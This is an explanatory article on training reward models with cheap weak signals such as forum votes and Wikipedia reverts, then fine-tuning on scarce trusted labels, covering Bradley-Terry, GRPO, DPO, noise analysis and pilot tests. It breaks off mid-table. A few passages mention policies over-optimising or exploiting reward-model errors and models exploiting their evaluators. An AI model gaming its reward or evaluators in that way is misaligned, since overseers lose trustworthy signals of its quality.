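# Pretraining on Weak Signals, Then Fine-Tuning with Human and AI Feedback When Labels Are Scarce

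## The two training stages and the terms they need

Language models learn which answers are good largely from human judgements, and careful judgements are expensive. One way to reduce this expense is to train in two stages. Developers first train on a large amount of cheap evidence about quality, such as votes on a forum or labels from a weaker model. They then adjust the result using a small number of judgements from the people whose standard they want the model to meet. The second stage usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write answers that score well with another model fitted to human judgements.

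Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this on an unusually large scale in *WorldPM*. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they randomly drew two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with the higher net vote as better. They trained a model on these pairs, then trained it further on several smaller sets, the smallest of which held about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of ratings by trained annotators.

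The ratings took much more work to collect than StackExchange votes, whose voters take no training course or test. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) engaged about 1,000 annotators in the United States. At least three of them rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly. The screening of annotators came mainly from the dataset's predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), whose annotators took a training course and then a test on 35 sample responses. The HelpSteer2 team and its vendor still discarded about half of the annotations, and ended with 10,681 pairs of responses. The 7,000 comparisons in *WorldPM* are presumably the pairs with different helpfulness ratings, since a tie expresses no preference.

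Forum votes cover a very wide range of questions, many of them technical, and the voters often know the subject. But voters may also favour an answer because it is early, long or funny. The HelpSteer2 ratings follow written guidelines, so they reflect a single standard of helpfulness, but they cover a much narrower range of prompts. The team removed prompts in languages other than English, as well as prompts containing code, which its annotators lacked the expertise to judge. A few thousand comparisons can teach a model how much detail to prefer, but can hardly teach it to recognise a correct proof.

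Developers train on the large set first because later training partly overwrites earlier training. If they mixed the two sets, the annotators' comparisons would make up about one pair in 2,100 and have almost no influence. Training on those comparisons last can correct the habits the model picked up from the voters, while the model keeps most of what it learned from the votes about good answers in general. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) named the first stage preference model pretraining (PMP) in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and found that it reduced the number of final comparisons a model needs.

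A *weak signal* is evidence about quality that is cheap and plentiful but noisy, biased or only loosely related to the target task. A *trusted label* is a judgement from the people whose standard counts. In many experiments a strong AI model stands in for those people, which makes the experiment affordable but its result less certain to hold for human experts.

### From pairs to scores

The *policy* is the model whose behaviour developers want to change. It receives a prompt and writes a response. A *preference pair* is two responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which is better. A *reward model*, or preference model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers normally build it by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs this number.

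A pair contains no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. It is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred response one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower, and it keeps growing as the preferred response's score falls further below the other's.

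The formula also shows how bad labels affect the scores. Suppose everyone would agree on a certain kind of pair, but a fifth of the votes on it are accidental errors. The best-fitting difference in scores is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The scores are closer together than they would be with clean labels, but they are in the right order, and the accidental errors average out with more pairs. Consistent errors are worse because more data reinforces them. If voters prefer longer answers whatever their content, the reward model learns to treat length as part of quality. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones and found that the label errors depended on the example and were harder to deal with than uniform noise.

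The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes nothing. The scores therefore rank answers to the same question but don't show whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another. Partly for this reason, HelpSteer2 trained its reward models to predict the annotators' ratings directly. It also argues that a rating holds more information than a choice between two responses, and that separate scores for verbosity and helpfulness keep a model from confusing the two.

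### From scores to behaviour

A reward model can improve answers without further training. In *best-of-N sampling*, the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues used this method to test how their 7,000 comparisons affected a policy's answers, and they also ran standard tests on the reward model itself. They ran reinforcement learning too, but with a reward model fine-tuned on in-house preference data, so *WorldPM* includes no run that goes from 15 million votes, through those 7,000 comparisons, to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

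Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard order of work: fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses, fit a reward model to preferences between its outputs, then train the policy to raise its score. Much recent work does the last step with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, 64 of them in the original work. The reward model scores each. Training then makes the responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less so, by maximising

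average over the group of [ratio × (score − group mean) / group standard deviation] − β × drift

The ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The full method works word by word and clips this ratio to limit how far a single update can go. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the first response gets an advantage of +1.41, the last gets −1.41 and the middle two get 0. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with another model about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves the memory that model would need. GRPO also suits Bradley-Terry scores, because subtracting the mean cancels any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for a given prompt.

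Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences between scores count as much as large ones. Scores of 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 produce exactly the same advantages as the scores above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of GRPO because it gives extra weight to prompts where the responses hardly differ. If the reward model was trained on few labels, differences this small may be only error, but GRPO would still enlarge them.

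The drift term, called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the policy close to its starting model. For each of the policy's responses, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, then averages the results. The term is zero when the two models agree, and the coefficient β sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it was trained on, and an unconstrained policy tends to collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

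The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. For the plain version of the objective, with raw scores, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(score/β), then rescales. One extra point of score makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. The factor is the same whether the extra point reflects a better response or a mistake by the reward model. Some recent work drops the penalty altogether. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematical problems with tools, does so to encourage exploration. This is less risky in mathematics, where a program can often check the answers, but it is a poor choice when the reward model is fitted to a few thousand opinions.

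Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact form above and solved it for the score. The result is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the response is under the policy than under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference, so it cancels:

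P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × log-ratio of A − β × log-ratio of B)

With DPO, developers can fit the policy directly to preference pairs, just as they would fit a reward model. The log-ratios still include the penalty for drift, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls an implicit constraint. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

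DPO's simplicity is a drawback when labels are scarce, because in its basic form it learns only from a fixed set of preference pairs. A separate reward model can score any number of new responses that no person has read, so the same labels can guide training on more responses, provided the scores are reasonably accurate.

### Where weak signals and AI feedback enter

A method can use weak signals to train the reward model or the policy, and most methods in this field differ in which of the two they train this way.

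| | Weak signals first | Trusted labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Pretraining on votes, edits or preferences from other models | Fine-tuning on annotators' comparisons or grades |
| Policy | Fine-tuning on popular answers or on a weaker model's labels; DPO on weak pairs | Reinforcement learning against the reward model; DPO on trusted pairs |

The choice affects how errors spread. A bias in the reward model reaches the policy only during reinforcement learning, so developers can test for it first. A bias that enters through the policy is already in the starting model, and the drift penalty then helps preserve it because it penalizes any change from that model, including improvements.

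*AI feedback* means judgements, grades or critiques from a model instead of a person. The term doesn't indicate how reliable they are. AI feedback fits in either column. A developer can have a large model compare a million pairs and use the results as one more weak signal. Or a model can take a few expert judgements and extend them to new responses while the policy trains, as in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). Reinforcement learning from AI feedback is called RLAIF.

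In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. This established the pattern of fitting a reward model and then optimising against it. Askell and colleagues added the extra stage in 2021, using data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. In 2022 Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published an RLHF-trained assistant and then Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against a list of written principles. Burns and colleagues point out that even this method begins with a phase of ordinary RLHF.

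### Why labels are scarce even when people can judge

Labels become scarce well before AI systems take actions too subtle for any human to understand, which is the case people often imagine when they discuss supervising advanced AI. Consider a coding agent that submits hundreds of changes a day to a large program. A competent engineer could decide whether any one change is sound and free of security holes by reading the surrounding code, the tests and the record of what the agent did. That might take an afternoon, so people do not have time to judge every change.

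The expert time available for each output matters most here. A total of 1,000 hours allows 36 seconds for each of 100,000 outputs, enough to notice bad grammar, or half an hour for each of 2,000 outputs, enough to follow an argument and find the flaw in it. With a fixed amount of expert time, the more labels training requires, the more obvious a fault must be for experts to catch it. If strong models learn from fewer examples, the best approach may be to buy far fewer labels than is usual today and spend far more on each. Delay also matters, because labels that arrive late apply to a policy that has since changed.

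Ye and Benton design their experiments for this case, where experts can judge outputs, but only a small number of them. When they trained directly on grades from their expert (a strong Claude model standing in for a human), they used on the order of 100,000 grades. If each grade took a human expert half an hour, that would be 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person.

There are decent reasons to think the need for labels will shrink in the long run, though the question is open. Larger models learn from fewer examples, especially after pretraining. Training can run through many rounds, and perhaps only the last few need high-quality data. A model could also learn from unlabelled text most of what there is to know about how people evaluate answers. It would then need only a tiny number of human labels to show which standard to follow, because the instruction to do what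 people intend is short for a model that can understand it.

The reasons to doubt that scarce labels will be enough are at least as concrete. A reward is a single number at the end of a long response, so it carries little information, and reinforcement learning from scratch has needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master simple video games. Pretraining provides a better starting point, but the labels must still supply whatever information the model lacks. Training that relies mostly on the model's own judgements may be unstable. A model that has learned exactly how its evaluators work can also exploit them more easily, and hiding the details is a weak defence if the model can work them out. Finally, tasks get harder as models take on more specialised jobs. The instruction may be short, but a specification of good work in drug design or diplomacy is long, and it grows with the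 specialisation.

The number of labels alignment needs affects what a laboratory should build. If it needs a great many, the laboratory has to delegate the labeling, and most of the effort goes into choosing and training annotators, checking their work and catching anyone who introduces errors on purpose. If it needs few, specialists can debate each one. The two-stage approach relies on few labels being enough, and in particular on label quality mattering most in the last rounds. It fails wherever the first stage leaves the model with a habit that the last few thousand labels don't remove.

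In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy continually as new choices came in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They also expect a million labels to be as effective as a billion, but this is an untested extrapolation. Although the tenfold saving they achieved is large, it still leaves a five-figure number of labels, far more than the handful that the most optimistic argument predicts.

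### Performance gap recovered

Comparing such methods requires a common scale. Burns and colleagues introduced *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between a baseline and the best attainable score that a method closes. Suppose a policy scores 40 out of 100 before training, and training on unlimited trusted labels would bring it to 79. A cheaper method brings it to 71. The gap is 39 points, the method gains 31 of them, and 31/39 is about 80%. The size of the gap comes from Ye and Benton, whose direct training on expert grades improved an 8-billion-parameter model's short stories by 39 points. Their fine-tuning methods recovered around 80% of that with up to 20 times fewer grades. (The starting score of 40 is only for illustration.)

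The baseline differs from study to study. Burns and colleagues use the score of the weak model that supplies the labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak). Ye and Benton use the score of the policy before training, so 80% in one paper is not equivalent to 80% in the other. A simple method's result is also a useful comparison. When Ye and Benton had a copy of the untrained policy do the grading, using expert labels only to decide when to stop, they recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on a second task, writing plans for alignment research.

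The top of the scale is less exact than a percentage suggests. Ye and Benton's direct training eventually made the policy's outputs lose their variety, so they stopped it manually and used the score at that point as the maximum. A two-point difference between runs is 5% of the gap on stories but 11% on research plans, where the whole gap was 18 points. Researchers can't compute the figure where labels are truly scarce, because finding the ceiling takes the missing labels. The measure therefore suits experiments in which trusted labels are plentiful and researchers ration them on purpose. It also ignores how many labels a method needs, so a method that recovers 80% of the gap with 500 labels scores the same as one that needs 50,000. To account for this, researchers use the label multiplier, the number of times more trusted labels it would take to reach the same score without the first stage.

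## Choosing a weak signal and testing it on a small trusted set

How many trusted labels a developer saves depends on which weak signal they start from. Many weak signals are records of things people did for their own reasons, such as voting on an answer, correcting an article or copying a reply, which a developer later treats as judgements of quality. This makes the records cheap, but it means that factors other than quality influence them.

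| Signal | What it records | Main cost | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Readers' approval of an answer | Filtering public archives | Time of posting, length, humour, the author's reputation, earlier votes |
| Acceptances, prizes, merged code | The decision of an editor, jury or maintainer | Filtering public archives, some of them small | Quotas, house taste |
| Reverted edits | An editor's view that a change made a text worse | Processing edit histories | Quarrels between editors |
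| Human text paired with model text | Who wrote each text | Generating one response per pair | Any habit of style that gives away the author |
| Larger model paired with smaller | Which model wrote each text | Generating two responses per pair | Differences of style, lucky answers from the smaller model |
| Labels from a weaker model | That model's choice | Computing time | The model's blind spots |
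| User behaviour | Copying, complaints, follow-up questions | Processing logs and protecting privacy | Habit, mood, the type of request |

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements of the first two kinds on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from mathematics to humour. Some texts have several signals. For example, a conference paper may have an acceptance decision, a prize and a citation count. A developer can therefore check whether the signals agree before paying for any labels.

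Votes are plentiful, and their distortions are well studied. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that altered the ratings of comments on a news site (101,281 comments, according to MIT News). An artificial positive rating made later readers 32% more likely to rate the comment positively and raised its final rating by 25%, while readers tended to correct artificial negative ratings. Part of the gap in votes between two comments may therefore come from the influence of the first few votes. Early comments also have an advantage. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental-health forums, simulated votes arriving at an even rate and landing at random on the comments already posted. The first 30% of comments received more upvotes in reality than in the simulation, so longer exposure doesn't fully explain their lead.

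The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. It labels a comment as better only if it outscored one that had been visible for at least as long. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that this rule avoids a bias towards older posts. The rule doesn't correct for length, however, and *Data Checklist* (2024) found that length accounts for more of the usable information in SHP's labels than in crowdworkers' ratings of model responses.

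Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred responses from several datasets, then applied DPO. With SHP, all three models scored below their untrained baselines, and restricting the topics or filtering by score didn't bring SHP level with the better datasets. This is weaker evidence against using SHP to train a reward model, because a reward model only scores text, while these policies also learned to write like Reddit commenters, which the AI judge probably disliked.

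Reverted edits avoid some of these problems because both versions come from the same article and differ mainly in the disputed change. But if most of the reverts undo vandalism, a model trained on them learns to recognise damage and learns little about the difference between a good answer and a very good one. Pairs of human and model text have a more serious problem, because if the human text is always the better one, a reward model can reach high accuracy just by detecting machine writing.

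User behaviour comes from the prompts a deployed model actually receives, but it is hard to interpret. A satisfied user may not copy the answer, so the absence of a copy isn't a negative label (*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, 2026). Some responses also attract more reactions than others of equal quality. *WildReward* (2026) extracted about 186,000 pieces of feedback from chat logs and had to allow for users who react badly when a model correctly refuses a request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of feedback, not just whether it was positive, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

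### Random and systematic error

Random errors are equally likely on every label, while systematic errors depend on some feature of the responses, such as length, and tend to favor the same kind of response.

The cost of random error can be worked out exactly. Take two responses whose true scores differ by d, so that a careful judge prefers A with probability p = sigmoid(d). If random errors flip a fraction e of the labels, the recorded label favours A with probability

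q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The Fisher information of a label measures how much it reveals about d. It is the square of the rate at which q changes with d, divided by the label's variance, q(1 − q). Since p changes with d at the rate p(1 − p), q changes at (1 − 2e) times that rate, and

information = (1 − 2e)² × [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)]

For an evenly matched pair, p and q are both 1/2 and the formula gives (1 − 2e)²/4. A clean label has e = 0 and gives 1/4, so a noisy label carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a clean one. At e = 0.2 this is 0.36, so it takes about three noisy labels to match one clean label. It takes about 11 at e = 0.35 and 100 at e = 0.45.

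These numbers are minimums, because random flips do more harm when careful judges strongly favor one option in a pair. If they would prefer A nine times out of ten, matching one clean label takes about 29 labels at e = 0.35.

Developers can estimate the factor from how often two annotators agree, without knowing any correct answers. If the annotators make independent errors at the same rate e, they agree with probability a = (1 − e)² + e², so 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)². Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement for Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which gives 0.26, so even a paid label can be worth only about a quarter of a clean one. The true figure may be lower, because shared habits make annotators agree more often without making them more accurate.

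A low price can make up for a lot of random error. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a pair with a human label costs $1.30, while a pair that models both write and label costs about one cent. At that ratio, the cheap pairs would be better value even if random errors flipped 45% of their labels. In the experiment, the cheap pairs gave better results at every budget where the two sources were compared. On helpfulness, however, their benefit levelled off within a few hundred dollars, and one model then got worse. Two of the three models passed that plateau with $13,000 worth of human comparisons, so they could still learn more. Random error alone wouldn't produce such a ceiling. Banerjee and colleagues suspect the cause is that all the cheap data came from a single 8-billion-parameter generator and a single judge.

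Extra labels can make up for random error but not for systematic error. Suppose a short answer is better than a longer one by half a point, but voters' preference for length favours the longer one by a full point. The short answer then ends up half a point behind and wins 38% of the votes, instead of the 62% it would win on quality alone. A hundred votes estimate its share to within about ten percentage points and ten thousand to within one, but both estimates centre on 38%.

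High training accuracy doesn't rule out a biased signal either. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) built a bias towards a certain format or towards wordiness into every training pair, and all the models fitted those pairs with over 99% accuracy. Experiments on noisy labels often flip a fixed share of the labels instead, as *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) does at 20% and 40%, but a method can pass that test and still fail when voters prefer long answers.

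Fine-tuning on trusted examples may not correct the errors a model learns from weak labels. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) prove this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* for a simple case, linear regression with fewer trusted examples than features. Their weak labels are correct on one half of the possible inputs and off by a small amount δ on the other. A model that learns from all the weak labels and then fits the trusted ones keeps an error of at least a constant times δ², however much weak data it has. If the trusted examples are instead used to choose which weak examples to train on, the error shrinks to zero. The proof assumes a perfect search for the best subset, and reward models are not linear regressions, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how large it is in practice.

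Discarding every pair on which an existing reward model disagrees with the voters copies that model's preferences, including its errors, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They trained models on only the discarded pairs. On questions with checkable answers, these models preferred the correct response only about 36% of the time, nearly the reverse of the 62 to 65% for models trained on the retained pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that the discarded votes express genuine preferences and shouldn't count as noise. The result doesn't establish this, because the filter selects pairs whose votes oppose the reward model, so random votes would produce the same reversal.

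### Using the size of the vote margin

Reducing votes to a winner and a loser throws information away, since 101 votes against 9 becomes the same label as 15 against 14. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, kept the counts. They start from a prior that favours neither response, a Beta(c, c) distribution, and update it with the votes. The mean of the result replaces the usual label of 1:

target = (votes for A + c) / (votes for A + votes for B + 2c)

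With c = 1, a count of 101 to 9 gives 0.91, 14 to 9 gives 0.60 and 15 to 14 gives 0.52. A single vote to none gives 0.67. The training loss becomes

−target × log P(A preferred) − (1 − target) × log P(B preferred)

For a given pair, this loss is lowest at a finite difference in scores, which is 2.3 for the 101-to-9 pair and 0.06 for the 15-to-14 pair. With a win-or-lose label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

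Cho and colleagues added this to DPO, trained on SHP and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers with those of the starting model. For a 7-billion-parameter model on general prompts, the vote-based version won 55% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 33%. Most of that gain didn't depend on the vote counts, because a version that gave every winner the same target of 0.7 won 52%. Sampling error could account for the remaining three points. On a smaller model, the vote-based version won 57% and ordinary DPO won 56%.

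The formula also treats each vote as an independent choice between the two responses. On Reddit, each comment has its own score, upvotes minus downvotes, and a voter may never have read the other comment. Voters also follow earlier votes, which widens margins further. In SHP, comments that won by large margins were about 15% longer than those that won by small ones, and vote-based training made the model's answers longer too. Using margins can therefore reduce random error while strengthening a systematic error, such as a bias toward longer answers.

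Wang and colleagues found little benefit from score margins on StackExchange. They trained separate models on pairs whose scores differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more. The closest pairs gave the worst result on one benchmark (80% against 84 to 86%) and the best on another (75% against 71% for the widest margins), and three others showed no steady trend. A developer can reasonably treat margins as one more option to test. The SHP dataset card on Hugging Face defines a field for the ratio of the two scores, so it is easy to compare a model trained on all pairs with one trained only on pairs above a chosen ratio.

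### A pilot test

A few hundred trusted pairs are enough to reject a bad signal before the expensive training run:

1. Collect 300 trusted pairs that match the prompts and responses the policy will deal with, and keep them out of all training. Have a second person judge 100 of them.
2. Draw the same number of pairs, perhaps 20,000, from each candidate signal.
3. Train a small reward model on each set, with the same starting model and settings.
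4. Measure how often each one gives the trusted choice the higher score. Do the same for a rule that always picks the longer response.
5. Break the errors down by length and by two or three broad topics fixed in advance.
6. Fine-tune each reward model on a few hundred other trusted pairs and measure again, since the candidate that starts best may not finish best.

Having a second person judge the same comparisons shows what accuracy is realistic. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers judged the same 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. A reward model that agrees with one of them on 62% of summary comparisons may therefore predict that person's judgements about as well as a colleague would.

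An accuracy p measured on n pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% on 300 pairs, this is 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 75%. Two reward models can be compared more precisely if they are tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs where exactly one model is right affect the comparison. Suppose the first model alone is right on 45 pairs and the second alone on 30. The first leads by 15 pairs, or 5 points, but the standard error is about (√75)/300, or 2.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. At the same rate of disagreement, a 2-point lead would need about 2,400 pairs to reach the usual 95% threshold. The pilot can therefore eliminate poor signals but can't rank close ones, so it's reasonable to choose between those on cost or coverage.

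Accuracy broken down by length often matters more than overall accuracy. Suppose the trusted choice is the longer response in 180 of the 300 pairs, and a reward model gets 153 of these right but only 57 of the other 120. Its overall accuracy is 70%, compared with 60% for always picking the longer response. But its accuracy is 85% when the trusted choice is longer and 48% when it is shorter, a gap about seven times its standard error. Differences between topics are harder to detect, because the standard error on 50 pairs is 6.5 points.

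Developers can also check a weak label without trusted labels by trying to predict it from facts outside the text, such as the time of posting or the author's follower count. If these facts predict the label well, the label partly measures them. Spangher and colleagues use a related test to find spurious influences in their data.

Results from small reward models don't always hold for large ones. Wang and colleagues found that some benefits of training on forum votes appear only in larger models, so a pilot with a small model can undervalue a signal. But some evidence suggests that judgements about data do carry over. Driss and colleagues used trusted pairs to give each weak pair its own weight. They calculated how a small change in each weight would alter the trained reward model's loss on the trusted pairs, adjusted the weights and trained again. The pair weights learned with a model of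 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of 1.5 to 7 billion.

This weighting can keep the useful part of a mixed source. On about 156,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, it cut the loss on separate science, mathematics and coding pairs from 0.66 to 0.56, where guessing would give 0.69. When Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from a Gemini model, the weighted mixture did better than the human labels alone, but the unweighted mixture did not. The science experiment used 6,796 trusted pairs to set the weights, far more than a pilot would have. In another test, they set aside 250 trusted pairs for weighting and trained on the rest. This gave a lower loss than training on all the trusted pairs at every budget they tried.

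## Pretraining a reward model on forum votes and edits

Askell and colleagues placed preference model pretraining between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning on human comparisons. The model makes a single pass through millions of pairs from public websites, then is fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand trusted pairs. Their models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters and had already trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

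### Turning votes and edits into pairs

Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million of the training pairs. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. For each question, they drew two answers with different scores. The logarithm excludes many pairs with similar vote counts. Answers with 12 and 20 upvotes both score 4, so they can't form a pair, but an answer with 30 upvotes scores 5 and can pair with either. An acceptance counts as much as doubling the votes. Wang and colleagues later counted an acceptance as one extra vote and allowed pairs that differed by only one vote.

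Each of the 1.1 million Reddit pairs consists of two comment threads under the same post that differ only in the last comment. The thread whose last comment has more upvotes counts as better, with no rule about posting time like the one SHP applies. Askell and colleagues used only communities they considered high-quality. They left out a popular one where readers judge each other's conduct, because it overlapped with one of their tests of moral judgement.

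Wikipedia editors often note the reason for a change, which in many cases is to reverse suspected vandalism. For each section that such an edit changed, Askell and colleagues labelled the restored version better than the vandalised one, which gave 1.4 million pairs. They trained on each source separately and on a mixture of all three, about 70% of it from Stack Exchange.

### Labelling texts as good or bad

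The obvious next step is to train the model to score the better text, A, above the worse one, B. Askell and colleagues got better results by splitting each pair into two comparisons, in which the text stays the same and only a label in front of it changes:

```
GOOD: A   preferred to   BAD: A
BAD: B    preferred to   GOOD: B
```

Both sides of the first comparison contain A. Because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between scores, any part of the score that comes from the text alone cancels, and only the effect of the label remains. The loss is lowest when

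score(GOOD: A) − score(BAD: A) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of pairs that texts like A win. For a text that wins three pairs in four, the difference should be 1.1, and for one that wins half of them it should be zero. The model therefore has to recognise quality, but nothing in its training determines whether A without a label scores higher than B without one.

Training directly on the ranked pairs does commit the model to that order, so if the target task ranks texts differently, fine-tuning first has to undo the old ranking. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained on good and bad labels were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on ranked pairs. The difference fell to about 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs. The results varied a lot between tests.

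Askell and colleagues checked their explanation with artificial data. They put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order and made a target task of comparing pairs, where the earlier symbol was better. Some models were first pretrained on a scrambled version of the order, with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, which affect roughly 3%, 11%, 38% and 85% of the symbols. The more scrambled the pretraining order was, the more target pairs a model needed, and with enough scrambling it did worse than a model with no pretraining. A model that had learned only whether each symbol belonged to the upper or lower half did about as well as one that had learned a moderately scrambled order.

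Binary good/bad labels are therefore a cautious choice. They discard useful detail when the voters' ranking closely matches the target, but they do less damage than ranked pairs when it doesn't. If a pilot test shows that the votes closely agree with the trusted labels, a developer has reason to try ranked pairs as well.

### The language-modelling loss and the end marker

Askell and colleagues also found that learning from the comparisons alone made a poor first stage. It helped when there were very few fine-tuning pairs, but with more of them the model ended up worse than one without the extra stage. They fixed this by training the model to predict the text of the better example at the same time:

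total loss = preference loss + language-modelling loss on the better example

The two terms had equal weight. Once the pairs have good and bad labels, the "better example" is whichever one has the correct label, so the model is also trained to predict weak answers marked as bad.

When Askell and colleagues used only the language-modelling loss in this stage, the model did about as well as one that had skipped the stage, so extra training on text prediction doesn't explain the improvement. They suspect that a model trained only on comparisons learns to rely on trivial features, such as text length or the frequency of certain words, and that also training it to predict the text keeps it from ignoring the content.

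They also put a special marker at the end of every text and computed the score there, which improved accuracy with and without pretraining. A last word or two can reverse the meaning of a statement, and without a marker the model has to guess whether the text is finished. The largest model that Wang and colleagues released also computes its reward at an end-of-text marker, according to Qwen's *WorldPM 72B*, the model's page on Hugging Face. (Qwen is the team at Alibaba that develops the underlying language models.)

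For pretraining, Askell and colleagues used 512 pairs per step and one tenth of the original language model's learning rate. For fine-tuning, they used 32 pairs per step and one hundredth of the original rate. They went through the larger fine-tuning sets once and the smaller ones four times.

### What the extra stage saved

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned on seven datasets. One contains people's choices between summaries of short articles. In another, HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five cover moral judgement, such as whether an action is acceptable or which of two situations is more pleasant.

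With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on the mixture clearly improved average accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters, but it didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less. Pretraining therefore helps most when the model is large and labels are very scarce. Askell and colleagues published most of these gains as curves without exact figures, so their results don't show precisely how many labels this pretraining can replace.

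The gains also appeared when the pretraining pairs had little in common with the final task. But each test came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning pairs, and only the one on summaries resembles judging an assistant's answers. The experiments measure the reward model's accuracy and don't include a policy trained with it. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the reward model, which is reasonable but ignores that a policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

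Askell and colleagues also tried pairing human text with machine text. They fine-tuned a language model of about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better Reddit comments, then replaced the worse comment in each pair with the model's output. Compared with using pairs of human comments, this improved results considerably on HellaSwag and somewhat on summaries, but not consistently on the moral tests. They point out that every wrong answer in HellaSwag is machine-written, as are many of the summaries, while the moral tests contain no machine text. Recognising machine writing helps a model on HellaSwag, but it won't help the model choose between two responses from the same policy.

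In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) pretrained reward models on the same three sources, fine-tuned them on human comparisons, and used them to train an assistant. This showed that the pretraining stage fits into ordinary RLHF, but they didn't isolate how much it contributed to the assistant's quality.

### Fifteen million votes

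Wang and colleagues asked what happens when this first stage becomes much larger. To compare forums, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three, then measured how often it scored the better response higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Test | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM, a published reward model |
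|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by Arena users | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
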